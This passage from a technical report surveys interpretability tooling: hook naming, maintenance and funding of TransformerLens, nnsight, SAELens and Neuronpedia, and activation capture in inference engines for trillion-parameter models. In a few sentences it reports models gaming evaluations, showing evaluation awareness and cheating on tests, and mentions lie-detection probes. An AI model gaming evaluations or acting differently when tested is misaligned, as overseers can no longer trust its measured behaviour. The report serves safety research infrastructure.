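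| MLP output | `blocks.8.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.8.mlp.hook_out` | `mlps_output[8]` |
| Attention weights | `blocks.8.attn.hook_pattern` | `blocks.8.attn.hook_pattern` | `attention_probabilities[8]` |
| Queries | `blocks.8.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.8.attn.q.hook_out` | None in version 1.3.0 |

Neuronpedia's interp-engine, released in August 2026, adds another naming scheme. Lin describes 34 standardized points that work for models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, including models with several residual streams. Some of the names, such as `resid_post`, resemble TransformerLens's legacy names. Diagrams on the interp-engine website show where each point lies in a model and give the code for reading it.

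The legacy names are the closest thing to a common standard, although TransformerLens now recommends the canonical ones. Many dictionaries use the legacy names to record where in a model they belong, and candle-mi, an independent library written in Rust, uses them too.

Translating between schemes is mostly mechanical, but TransformerLens' documentation can be misleading in places. It lists `attn.hook_out` as the canonical name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, which used to refer to different vectors. The first was what attention adds to the residual stream, and the second was the stream after that addition. If the stream is $(3, 1, 2)$ and attention adds $(0, 1, -1)$, the first vector is $(0, 1, -1)$ and the second is $(3, 2, 1)$. Both have the same width, so checking array shapes won't distinguish them. A researcher can check by adding the attention output to the stream that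 entered the layer and comparing the sum with the stream after attention.

The guides also conflict on when the legacy names work. According to the compatibility guide, they exist only after the user turns on compatibility mode, but the migration guide uses them on a newly loaded model.

Even a correct name can refer to different things in different model families. In compatibility mode, the legacy names for the inputs to an attention head's queries, keys and values normally give the residual stream before normalization. In OLMo 2, which normalizes at a different place in the layer, they give the stream after attention. The compressed attention in DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models has no clean equivalent, so the bridge omits these names. A program that compared several model families would have to check the definitions for each one.

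### How well SAELens works with each library

SAELens works most smoothly with the old TransformerLens class. SAELens's `HookedSAETransformer` attaches a dictionary to the model, so a researcher can read or change features during a run with one call. It can also add an error term, as circuit-tracer does, so that attaching the dictionary doesn't alter the model's output until the researcher changes a feature.

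`SAETransformerBridge` offers nearly the same interface for models that only the new class supports, such as Gemma 3, but SAELens labels it a beta feature. For models that both classes support, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the guide recommends the older class as more mature. That advice is becoming risky because TransformerLens plans to remove `HookedTransformer` in its next major version and, according to its *AGENTS.md* (instructions for AI coding agents contributing to the library), the maintainers have suspended the end-to-end tests for `HookedTransformer`. A new program would be better off using the bridge, and could pay someone to finish SAELens' support for it.

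With nnsight or plain Hugging Face code, SAELens has no special class. The researcher extracts an activation, passes it to `encode`, and does any intervention by hand. Some dictionaries record a separate Hugging Face hook name to help with this. SAELens' examples are useful, but they need care:

- The plain PyTorch example checks whether a layer returns an array or a tuple. The nnsight example assumes a tuple, which is no longer true of every model family.
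- The nnsight example for removing features replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and doesn't add the error term. Any effect on the output is therefore a mixture of the missing features and ordinary reconstruction error.

A researcher can separate the two by running the reconstruction without removing any features and comparing the outputs, or by adding only the change in the reconstruction to the original activation.

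### Converting dictionaries and sharing results

SAELens' loaders are the main way to convert dictionaries between groups' formats. A small reference file is a good way to test a conversion. According to candle-mi, its developers wrote a script that runs Gemma 2 2B in PyTorch, encodes the layer-0 activations with Google's original dictionary file, and saves the results, which they compare with their Rust code's output. If every released dictionary came with a few tokens and their correct feature values, users could detect most of the mismatches described above within minutes.

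NDIF has proposed the INterpretability Interchange Format (INIF), which stores texts that a model has processed or generated, token by token, with labels, scores and the results of interpretability methods attached. It can import logs from Inspect AI, a framework for evaluating models, so a researcher could mark the tokens where a model cheated on a test and study them in nnsight. INIF doesn't store dictionaries or specify what a hook name means.

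There is little sign that anyone outside NDIF uses the format. On NDIF's *National Deep Inference Fabric* page in April 2026, the format's project had one star (a GitHub bookmark), compared with 891 for nnsight. It had no copies by other developers and no reported issues, and nobody had updated it since February. The only release is version 0.0.1, and its developers warn that the format may change without notice. A program could adopt the idea with little work, but it would not gain an existing community of users.

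### Checks between engines

For each new adapter, TransformerLens requires a run of its verification suite and a test that compares the bridge's logits with Hugging Face's. Both models have to use 32-bit numbers and eager attention, or their logits will differ for harmless reasons. When a small difference remains, the developers repeat the comparison at higher precision, which shrinks a rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude but doesn't shrink a difference caused by a bug, according to TransformerLens.

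The test suite also loads the bridge with raw weights, with full processing, and with the old names but no processing. If only the processed version gives wrong values, the fault is probably in the processing. The maintainers have to repeat these checks whenever they move to a new release of Hugging Face's library.

nnterp has no model code of its own to compare with Hugging Face's. Dumas packaged its loading tests so that researchers can also run them on their own models. These tests don't compare activations with stored reference values, so they wouldn't reveal that a dictionary expects centered activations.

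Comparing logits wouldn't reveal it either, because the original and centered models in the example above make identical predictions even though a feature fires in only one of them. Matching outputs are good evidence that an engine runs the model correctly, but confirming that a dictionary will get the right input requires comparing activations at each hook point.

In the broadest comparison, Neuronpedia checked interp-engine against Hugging Face's library and other interpretability engines on more than 50 models. The team found wrong outputs in other engines, helped fix them, and plans to repeat the comparison periodically. Lin's announcement doesn't name the engines, describe the errors, or specify whether the comparison covered activations at all 34 points or only the models' final outputs.

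The announcement doesn't link Lin's comparison to either of the two public errors described earlier: the misplaced position information in the bridge's DeepSeek attention, and the change in `transformers` 4.54 that silently altered nnsight scripts. Researchers who used another engine before August 2026 therefore can't tell from the announcement whether their results were affected. Neuronpedia has published its comparison scripts in interp-engine's code repository, so a program could run them on the engine versions and models it planned to use.

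## Who maintains and documents these projects?

Most of the tools have only one or two people to find and fix errors like these. nnsight has three software engineers at a university.

### TransformerLens and its three maintainers

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022 but no longer runs it. In March 2024, Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote SAELens, asked Bryce Meyer to take over as primary maintainer. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes himself as a software engineer with almost 15 years of experience, not a researcher, who had become much more involved in AI safety over the previous nine months. Users had submitted pull requests (proposed code changes), and many had waited a long time for a reply. Working part time, Meyer dealt with all of them in his first month and merged about 30, from around 20 people.

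In 2025 Meyer sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his work on what became TransformerBridge, and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal was $30,000, which would have let Meyer manage the library for the rest of the year.

A supporter of the appeal, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens. Some belonged to Meta and to the AI safety research groups Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR. Even the appeal's full goal came to at most $60 per repository. Meyer's $10,000 for two months equals $60,000 a year, far less than an experienced engineer could earn at an AI company.

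Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months. Meyer later reported that he had funding to work full-time until the end of the year.

By February 2026 Meyer needed to step back, and Jonah Larson became primary maintainer. Larson is also a software engineer, with ten years of experience. He had worked with Meyer on earlier projects and heard about TransformerLens from him. He followed the work on version 3.0 from the summer of 2025 and began contributing that autumn. He named no funder for his own work when he announced version 3.0. In June 2026 the TransformerLens project description listed both men as maintainers, but its credits still named only Meyer.

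Both handovers seem to have gone well, but each happened because somebody knew a suitable engineer who was willing to take over. An emergency program could easily afford several full-time maintainers. It would do better to hire them early, so that they can learn the code while the current maintainers are still there to help, as Larson did with Meyer for several months.

### NDIF's federal grant

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF, whose team also develops nnsight. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a summary of the federal award record, lists the grant as running from May 2024 to April 2028. NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, up from $1.6 million at the start.

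The grant is 300 times Meyer's full goal, but it also funds NDIF's computing service and national training program. The grant's length may matter more to users than its size. A one-year emergency program that began in late 2026 would finish well before the grant ended, but a two-year program would run several months past it.

NDIF lists nine staff on its website. David Bau directs the project with four other investigators, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman is the principal software engineer, Michael Ripa and Adam Belfki are research software engineers, and Emma Bortz handles technical outreach. A board of 11 people from other institutions advises on strategy.

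On 10 April 2026, nnsight had 51 open issues (bug reports and requests) and 12 open pull requests. The NDIF server had 13 issues and 9 pull requests, and nnterp, now one of NDIF's repositories, had 6 issues and 4 pull requests. A team of three engineers could plausibly keep up with this many, but the totals don't show how long users wait for an answer or how serious the bugs are.

### Decode Research, SAELens and Neuronpedia

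SAELens and Neuronpedia both belong to Decode Research, which Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom helped found. Decode operates through a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro Inc, which receives and administers money on its behalf.

SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch*, a February 2026 software directory entry, lists Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as the library's maintainers. The same four are listed as authors in SAELens's requested citation, but at least two of them have moved on. Bloom writes in his discussion-site profile, *Joseph Bloom*, that he now runs the White Box Evaluations Team at the UK AI Security Institute. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, a donor regrets that Tigges is leaving Decode, because he was the main person there with a research background. The donor agreed to fund Chanin's work in full, partly to replace that expertise.

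Chanin is the SAELens author most clearly still working on the library. The repository had 58 contributors by December 2025, which suggests that many people can fix a small bug or add a loader. Far fewer would know whether a change to the training code might subtly make dictionaries worse.

Neuronpedia depends heavily on Lin. Neuronpedia's website lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters but doesn't give amounts. Some of the money has been for narrow tasks. In Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Decode asks for help paying to compute Gemma Scope's feature dashboards, having already produced about 20% of them. The donor expected to pay for at least part of the rest.

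If Lin stopped work, the site's contents would probably survive, because Decode publishes its code and data under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and run them. But a program that ran its own copy would have to learn the code without help from Lin, who knows it best.

### Releases and reviewers

All four projects are active. The table shows how many people each project lists as maintainers or engineers, but this number is only a rough guide to how many could review a change to its core code.

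| Project | Recent releases | Likely reviewers of core changes |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Version 3.0 in April 2026 | 2, one of whom has stepped back |
| nnsight and NDIF | nnsight 0.8.4 in November 2026 | 3 |
| SAELens | 6.0 to 6.20 between July and October 2025; still on version 6 in April 2026 | 1 or 2 of the 4 named |
| Neuronpedia | Nine announcements from November 2025 to November 2026 | Lin, perhaps with others at Decode |

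Some of these projects release new versions often. piwheels' *transformer-lens* lists 25 releases of TransformerLens 2 between June 2024 and June 2025. According to piwheels, SAELens 6.3.0 came out four days after 6.0.0. Frequent releases get fixes to users quickly, but they also make it easy for two teams to end up running different code. A program with hundreds of researchers would need to choose one version of each library and upgrade everyone together.

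Semantic versioning makes upgrades less risky. Developers raise the first part of a version number when they remove something that users' code might depend on, the second when they add something, and the third when they fix a bug. Meyer adopted this convention for TransformerLens 2.0 because earlier releases had renamed parts of the library without warning, so code written for version 1.0 might not run on version 1.17. TransformerLens 3 and SAELens 6 both came with migration guides, but the same code may produce different numbers after either upgrade because both changed default settings.

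nnsight's version number is still below 1.0, which by convention means that the interface may change at any time. The change from recorded graphs to code that runs alongside the model was a large one, and a program should expect more.

NNsight has stronger protection against tampering. GitHub's automated build system signs each release file, and the software index PyPI checks the signature. For version 0.8.4, PyPI confirmed on 23 November 2026 that the files came from the expected publisher. An attacker would have to compromise the project's repository or build system to get altered code past this check, because a stolen password wouldn't be enough. The signature doesn't show that the code is free of bugs or security holes.

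### The suspended HookedTransformer tests

TransformerLens's acceptance tests load complete models, such as GPT-2 and a 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, to check that they work end to end. In June 2026, the project's *Contributing* guide warned that the acceptance tests for the HookedTransformer class were quarantined. Changes to that class would therefore be merged "essentially untested at the acceptance level", and contributors had to check them by hand with extra care.

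According to the project's list of suspended tests from the same week, TransformerLens had switched off three whole test files, one for HookedTransformer and two for related classes that handle encoder models such as BERT. The list describes this as a significant gap and makes restoring the tests a priority. The stated reason is "CI test pollution", which usually means that one test changes something that later tests share, such as a loaded model, so a later test can fail even though the code it checks is correct.

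The contributing guide on the TransformerLens website had no such warning in mid-May 2026, but this is weak evidence that the tests were running then. The website is built from the main branch of the code, which changes only with each release under the system Meyer set up in 2024, so the website can be out of date.

It isn't clear that the maintainers have fixed the problem. As of September 2026, TransformerLens' testing rules, *Tests*, still refer contributors to the list of quarantined tests and don't specify whether these three files are on it. The rules forbid skipping a failing test just to get a change accepted, so the maintainers evidently meant the quarantine as an exception.

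Other tests still exercise the class. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an automatic report from 9 May, found that tests ran 66% of the file's 827 statements. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/* gives 77% for what appears to be the same file in April 2025. The fall could be due to suspended tests or to new code without tests.

The quarantine matters little for new work on TransformerBridge, which has its own tests. It matters more to anyone repeating an older result, because a change in version 3 could break HookedTransformer without the maintainers noticing. As with SAELens, the safest choice is to install the version the original researchers used.

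The automatic tests also use small models, because they run on GitHub's free machines. The largest model listed in the September rules as ready for quick tests is the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A program that worked mainly with models a hundred times larger would have to build and run its own tests.

### What happens when HookedTransformer goes

TransformerLens's documentation, including *Model Tables*, warns that the next major version will remove HookedTransformer. In April 2026, Larson was slightly less definite, listing the removal among his goals for the following year and promising to tell users "if and when" the decision became official. Old code will keep working throughout version 3.

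A published script will keep working after version 4 comes out if its user installs an earlier version. But anyone who downloads a paper's code and installs the newest TransformerLens, as people often do when the code doesn't specify a version, will find that the HookedTransformer class no longer exists. Many of the 500 repositories in Ali's count probably use this class, because it was the library's main way to load a model when he counted them.

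An old version gets harder to keep using over time because it won't support new models and may need old versions of PyTorch or Hugging Face's library that conflict with a project's other software. A team that expects to build on published code, rather than just check it once, should move it to the bridge.

Moving a script takes more than changing the name of one class:

- The script may need compatibility mode to reproduce the old activations.
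- Short model names such as "gpt2" still work but will disappear in the next major version, so the script should use the full Hugging Face name.
- The old hook names may go as well. Larson calls their removal a candidate for version 4.
- At launch, the bridge had no equivalent of some loading options, such as `first_n_layers`, which loads only the start of a model.

A coding agent could do most of this quickly. A researcher would still want to run both the old and new scripts and compare their activations.

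### What a new engineer can learn from

An engineer who knows Python but not interpretability could probably do something useful with TransformerLens on the first day, since three lines of code load GPT-2, run it on a sentence and return every activation. The best next step is ARENA, a training program for alignment researchers. Callum McDougall wrote its interpretability course using TransformerLens, with exercises and solutions, and has called the library invaluable in creating the course.

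In one ARENA tutorial, students write GPT-2 from scratch. In another, they study induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. In a third, they repeat a well-known analysis of how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", using activation patching to find which attention heads lead the model to "Mary". These tutorials are good preparation for circuit research on small models, but they don't cover how to run a model spread over many machines.

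TransformerLens's reference pages are fairly reliable on details. The project builds them from descriptions inside the code and runs their examples as tests, so a broken example should visibly fail. The written guides don't have this protection, which may be why they disagree about when the old hook names work.

Changing the library has become easier too. When Meyer took over in 2024, he found that many users didn't know how to add a model. There is now an adapter template to copy and two guides, one to the steps of writing an adapter and one to reading a Hugging Face model's code. Larson also planned a command to generate an adapter's outline and clearer messages when part of an adapter is wrong.

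NNsight's introduction has short working examples of the main tasks, including editing a layer, computing gradients, running several prompts together and sending an experiment to NDIF. A separate document explains how the library works internally. NDIF also keeps a "cookbook" in which it aims to implement most published interpretability methods. The NSF award also covers training for researchers and students across the United States. NDIF is developing this training with a network of 63 universities and colleges, and it includes online modules, course materials and workshops.

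SAELens offers five browser-based tutorial notebooks on dictionaries, covering how to load one, interpret its features, train a new one, and train and test on synthetic data. Neuronpedia has interactive documentation for most of its API, so an engineer can try a request on the page before writing any code. This documentation helps people use the site, but Lin's warning about poor documentation concerned the code behind the site. An emergency program's engineers would have to understand that code to run and change their own copy.

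Both model-access libraries also provide instructions for AI coding agents. Users can install those from NNsight's developers in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and TransformerLens's repository contains files listing which tests agents should run and which shortcuts they should avoid. Current instructions are useful because an agent has probably learned from years of code for HookedTransformer and older versions of nnsight. Without them, it may write code for a design that the library's developers have abandoned.

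### User feedback and repeated results

The maintainers have learned what users need mainly by talking to them. Meyer spoke to about a dozen people before releasing version 2.0, and one of their most common complaints was that the library didn't support the models they wanted. In April 2026, Larson announced a survey that would stay open indefinitely. An alignment program would learn little from either the conversations or the survey about people who tried the library and gave up, because they are the least likely to respond.

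Individual researchers have also used these tools to repeat published results. Besides the ARENA exercise, TransformerLens's project description links to Connor Kissane's partial replication of Anthropic's work on induction heads. These examples show that a determined person can reproduce a famous result on a small model, but not how much of the field's published code still runs, or gives the same results when it does. An emergency program could find out in a week or two by choosing 50 of the dependent repositories at random, installing each from its own instructions and comparing its results with those in the paper.

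## Can the tools handle models of a trillion parameters?

Repeating a famous result on GPT-2 takes one GPU, but the largest open-weight models need many. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang inference engine. At two bytes each, one trillion parameters take 2 terabytes, while a machine with eight 80-gigabyte H100 GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Developers shrink the weights by storing them in fewer bits, but the model still has to run across several GPUs.

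Smaller models can't always substitute for larger ones in research. *vLLM-Lens* reports that Read and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed evaluations, and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, showed awareness of them. Read and colleagues didn't find the same behavior in smaller models.

Companies serve models of this size with inference engines, which run a model quickly across many processors. The leading free engines are vLLM and SGLang. *vLLM-Lens* estimates that Hugging Face's library, which TransformerLens and ordinary nnsight depend on, is roughly ten times slower than vLLM.

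### Why ordinary hooks fail inside an inference engine

An engine handles a request in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, and during decode it generates the answer one token at a time. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes four techniques that speed up engines but make activations hard to collect.

Continuous batching merges requests as they arrive. Hugging Face's code stores a batch in a three-dimensional array that keeps the prompts separate. An engine with continuous batching instead lays the token vectors end to end in a two-dimensional array, so three requests of 5, 3 and 4 tokens become 12 rows. Code such as `activation[:, -1] = 0`, written to zero the last token of each prompt, then zeroes the last coordinate of all 12 vectors, including those from other people's requests. It fails silently, as the nnsight scripts did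 after `transformers` 4.54. To find the right vectors, a hook needs the boundaries between requests, which here are 0, 5, 8 and 12.

Engines also cut long prompts into chunks to limit memory use. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, a prompt of 10,000 tokens goes through the model in three passes. A hook that edits the last token in each pass would edit three tokens, two of them in the middle of the prompt.

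Tensor parallelism splits each layer over several GPUs. In an MLP split over eight, each GPU computes some of the neurons, $h_k$, and multiplies them by its own slice of the output matrix, $W_k$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_1 h_1 + W_2 h_2 + \cdots + W_8 h_8$$

Each GPU's term is as wide as the residual stream, so it looks like a finished activation. If two GPUs compute $(3, -1)$ and $(-2, 2)$, the MLP's output is $(1, 1)$, but a hook that runs before the sum on the first GPU would record $(3, -1)$. After the GPUs add their terms, each holds a copy of the total. A researcher needs to read only one copy but has to make any change on every GPU, or the copies will no longer match. Adding a steering vector to each of eight terms before the sum would add it to the output eight times.

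CUDA graphs cause a different problem. The engine records the GPU operations for one step and replays them, which saves the time the CPU would spend launching each one. The replay skips the model's Python code, so a hook attached after the recording never runs, and an `if` statement keeps the branch it took during the recording. Users can switch CUDA graphs off, but the engine then generates text more slowly.

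When a model is too large for one machine, inference engines often add pipeline parallelism. Each machine holds consecutive layers and sends its activations to the next, according to vLLM's guide to distributed inference. An experiment that copies an activation from layer 5 to layer 50 may therefore have to move it between machines.

Hooks can also change the numbers they measure. Engines fuse neighboring operations, and a hook placed between them forces the GPU to write out an intermediate result, often rounded to 16 bits. Yu, Xiong and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-0.6B in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026). Hooks on the queries and keys slightly altered the output at 16 bits, while most other hooks left it identical. None could read the attention scores, because fast attention routines don't store them.

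### Why reading costs more than steering

Steering moves little data because the vector it adds is already on the GPU. Reading activations requires copying them to main memory over a connection much slower than the GPU's own memory.

IBM's vLLM Hook plugin slows a model much more when it copies activations than when it steers. In IBM's demonstration with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, a run took about 2.7 seconds with or without steering, compared with 25.1 seconds for steering in Hugging Face's library. But when Yu and colleagues used the plugin to copy the residual stream from every layer, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long as without the plugin, and later tokens took 5 to 8 times as long. The plugin pauses the model for every copy and prevents vLLM from replaying its CUDA graphs.

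Yu and colleagues' own tool, DMI-Lib, avoids both problems. It captures activations with a GPU operation that the engine can record in its graph. This operation copies each activation into a reserved area of GPU memory, and a separate thread moves the data out while the model keeps running. In Yu and colleagues' own tests, with seven hooks per layer on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, DMI-Lib added between 0.4% and 6.8% overhead. Nobody seems to have tried it on a very large model.

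DMI-Lib is still limited by the speed of the connection. In a test of prompt processing alone, a small set of hooks added 13% to 32% to the running time. Turning on all 325 hooks, including those for attention patterns, added 575% to 726%. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Researchers working with big models therefore have to choose which activations to collect, rather than keep everything as `run_with_cache` does on GPT-2.

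### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute released vLLM-Lens in April 2026 as a free plugin for vLLM. It suits methods such as steering and probes (small classifiers that test an activation for a property such as dishonesty).

A researcher adds a setting to a normal vLLM request, either to get the residual stream at certain layers or to supply a steering vector. The plugin attaches the hooks it needs. On each pass through the model, it finds where each request begins and ends in the merged batch and applies each operation only to the request that specified it. vLLM can steer one request, collect activations from another and answer a third normally in the same batch.

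The plugin applies steering on every GPU that shares a layer but reads activations from only one. It compresses the captured activations losslessly, holds them in main memory and returns them with the model's answer. It also works with the evaluation framework Inspect, so a test can score both a model's written answer and a probe's output on its activations. Before the plugin, researchers often generated text in vLLM and then ran that text through the model again in Hugging Face's library to get the activations.

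To measure speed, the developers generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B on one GPU and saved one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's library, 10.6 times faster than nnsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM alone, so most of its advantage over Hugging Face's library comes from vLLM itself.

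The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. The developers warn that they had tuned vLLM-Lens on the test cluster. They ran every library with its default settings, changing only the batch size where necessary, and an expert user of the other libraries might have gotten better results from them. They also don't say which version of TransformerLens they used, and that library replaced its main class the same month.

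In a second test, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples. Each machine had four H100s.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

The Kimi K2.5 run used about 71 minutes of GPU time in total, versus about 4 for Gemma 3 27B. A research group with access to four such machines could run dozens of these evaluations in a day. This is good evidence that reading activations is practical at a trillion parameters, although the test measured speed, not how well the probes detected lies.

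vLLM-Lens's main limitation is that it reaches only the residual stream. That is enough for most probes, for steering and for the residual-stream dictionaries that make up much of the released suites, but not for identifying which attention head or MLP added something to the stream. The developers report that coding agents can add further hooks fairly easily, and recommend nnsight or TransformerLens for other kinds of work.

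### How nnsight compares now

nnsight 0.6.3 was slower on vLLM than plain Hugging Face code was on its own, although the engine underneath was about ten times faster. The *vLLM-Lens* developers attribute most of this to problems that nnsight's maintainers were already fixing. They tried the unreleased fix and found it as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU, but 1.9 times slower on four.

Besides the difference in speed, nnsight's vLLM version that April didn't support pipeline parallelism and worked with only one release of vLLM. It also ran out of memory when running small models on more than about 100 examples, so the developers couldn't include it in their test on several machines.

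NNsight version 0.8.4 came out seven months later. The release page lists support for vLLM but gives no speeds, and nobody appears to have published a comparison between version 0.8 and vLLM-Lens. If the fix worked as well in the released version as in the trial, the two tools should be about equally fast on one GPU. It is unclear whether nnsight can now run a trillion-parameter model across several machines. This matters because nnsight offers much more flexible interventions than vLLM-Lens.

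Yu and colleagues also tested nnsight, but on Hugging Face's library. With seven hooks per layer, nnsight's average overhead was 62%, compared with 47% for ordinary PyTorch hooks. For this kind of work, nnsight is therefore only a little slower than hand-written hooks, and the choice of engine matters far more.

### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire wanted to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire made a fork (a modified copy) of SGLang, which it chose over vLLM because it expected SGLang to need fewer code changes.

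Two decisions kept the work manageable:

- Goodfire captured the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their shares of the MLP output. Each GPU then held the complete vector, and nothing had to be pieced together.
- It collected activations only during prefill. Training an SAE requires activations from existing text, so the model doesn't have to write anything while the activations are being saved. CUDA graphs matter mostly for decode, and Goodfire could leave them off.

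The rest of the pipeline resembles DMI-Lib. The forward pass copies each activation to a buffer on the GPU and continues. One thread moves the data to main memory, and another splits the merged batches back into separate texts, works out each token's original position and writes the result to disk. Goodfire needed the separated texts and token positions to match billions of vectors to the words they came from.

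Goodfire reports 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. For 3 billion tokens, this gives

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{14{,}000} \approx 214{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 60 \text{ hours}$$

on one machine, or six hours on ten, as Goodfire claims. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $1,400. Goodfire also estimates that a simple approach running at 100 tokens per second would take over a year. The correct figure is 347 days, so that is a slight exaggeration.

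The compressed activations from one layer took up about 33 terabytes, or 11,000 bytes per token. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token, which would take up 14,336 bytes uncompressed at 16 bits per number, so compression saved a little under a quarter of the space.

Goodfire trained one SAE on this data and used its features to steer the model. Turning features up or down while the model was still reasoning changed both the reasoning and the answer. The evidence is selected examples and a live demonstration. Goodfire doesn't report how many features the SAE has, how well it reconstructs activations, or how often steering has the intended effect. It also doesn't appear to have released the fork, so other teams would have to write the code themselves, but they can copy the design, which the company explains in useful detail.

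### interp-engine

Neuronpedia built interp-engine to run its website. The engine uses vLLM by default and can read or change activations at its standardized hook points while the model generates text. A companion tool estimates which GPUs a model and choice of hook points will need.

Lin claims that interp-engine has over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library "for large models like Deepseek-V4-Flash", but in his demonstration the advantage on the same model is only about sevenfold. The figures probably differ because throughput usually counts the tokens from all the requests an engine handles at once, while the demonstration times one generation with the Jacobian lens. Engines gain most when they have many requests to combine, so a team processing a million prompts would benefit from the larger gain, while someone exploring a model interactively would notice something closer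 to the smaller one.

Neuronpedia publishes benchmark results for several models in `results-latest.md`, but the developer ran these tests itself. The headline claim also doesn't cover a trillion-parameter model, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters.

DeepSeek-V4 presents another difficulty that future large models may share. LMSYS lists "manifold-constrained hyper-connections" among the model's new features. These replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, which the model mixes at each layer. Most existing tools and dictionaries are built for one vector per token at each layer. interp-engine has hook points for the parallel streams, but a researcher still has to decide whether to train a dictionary on one stream, on all of them together or on the mixture that enters each layer.

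### Keeping up with the engines

All of these add-ons depend on code that changes constantly. vLLM (2026) merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. Its developers acknowledge that a change can work on one type of GPU but slightly alter a model's outputs on another. A team that collects activations for months could therefore get slightly different values after an upgrade.

Interpretability tools depend most on the least stable parts of an inference engine. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes a complete rewrite of the code that runs the model, with no changes to vLLM's public interface. The rewrite could still break vLLM-Lens, which reads internal records to find the boundaries between requests, or DMI-Lib, which replaces some of the engine's internal functions.

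vLLM now has a feature of its own that saves the residual stream from chosen layers to files. Its maintainers have a reason to keep that working, because other people use the data to train small draft models that speed up generation. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers, it covers fewer kinds of activation than DMI-Lib and doesn't capture them during both prefill and decode. For training SAEs on existing text, it may be all that a team needs.

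### What a full dictionary suite would take

Nobody has published a full dictionary suite for a model anywhere near a trillion parameters. Goodfire's SAE covers only one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking.

A model with many more parameters doesn't necessarily need a much more expensive suite of dictionaries, because a dictionary's size depends on its number of features and the width of the residual stream. Gemma 3 27B, which Gemma Scope 2 covers at every layer, has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, while Kimi K2 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Most of Kimi K2's extra parameters are in its experts, which don't widen the stream. With the same number of features per layer, a residual-stream suite for Kimi K2 would therefore be only about a third larger than Gemma's.

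Goodfire's figures give a rough idea of the rest. Saving all 61 layers for 3 billion tokens would take

$$61 \times 33 \text{ TB} \approx 2{,}000 \text{ TB}$$

or 2 petabytes, far less than the 110 petabytes that Google stored for Gemma Scope 2. Even if a team could capture only one layer per run, 61 runs of six hours would take about 15 days on ten machines. Capturing several layers at once would be faster, as long as the disks could keep up. At 14,000 tokens per second, all 61 layers produce about 9 gigabytes of compressed data per second on each machine.

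These estimates are probably too low. Larger models represent more concepts and finer distinctions, as Goodfire points out, so they need more features and more text. Goodfire calls its 3 billion tokens an initial pass, and Google used at least 4 billion even for the smallest dictionaries in its first suite. No public experiment shows how many features a trillion-parameter model needs. Still, a well-funded team could afford several times these amounts, and the estimates show no obvious technical barrier to a residual-stream suite.

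### Why circuit tracing is further behind

Attribution graphs need transcoders at every layer, and the largest model with released transcoders is Gemma 3 27B. Most of the available examples are for much smaller models. Neuronpedia features graphs for Gemma 2 2B and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model whose graphs Anthropic made with its own tools. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* lets users choose between two sets of transcoders, again for Gemma 2 2B.

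Graphs are harder to scale than SAEs, partly because circuit-tracer finds the connections between features with backward passes. Inference engines are built to run models forward and don't keep the intermediate results that a backward pass requires, so a team would have to use slower software or write its own. Lin lists circuit tracing among the jobs that interp-engine does for Neuronpedia, but the speeds in his announcement are for the Jacobian lens.

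Mixtures of experts also raise a research question, because a transcoder imitates one MLP, while nearly every layer in a model like Kimi K2 has hundreds of small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. One transcoder could imitate the whole layer, or each expert could have its own. Separate transcoders would show the router's choices but multiply the number of dictionaries. Qwen-Scope has only residual-stream dictionaries for its mixtures of experts, so they don't help settle which approach works better.

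Cross-layer transcoders would be larger still. With 61 layers, there are 1,891 pairs of layers that a feature could read from and write to. At 16,384 features per layer, the decoder weights alone come to

$$1{,}891 \times 16{,}384 \times 7{,}168 \approx 222 \text{ billion}$$

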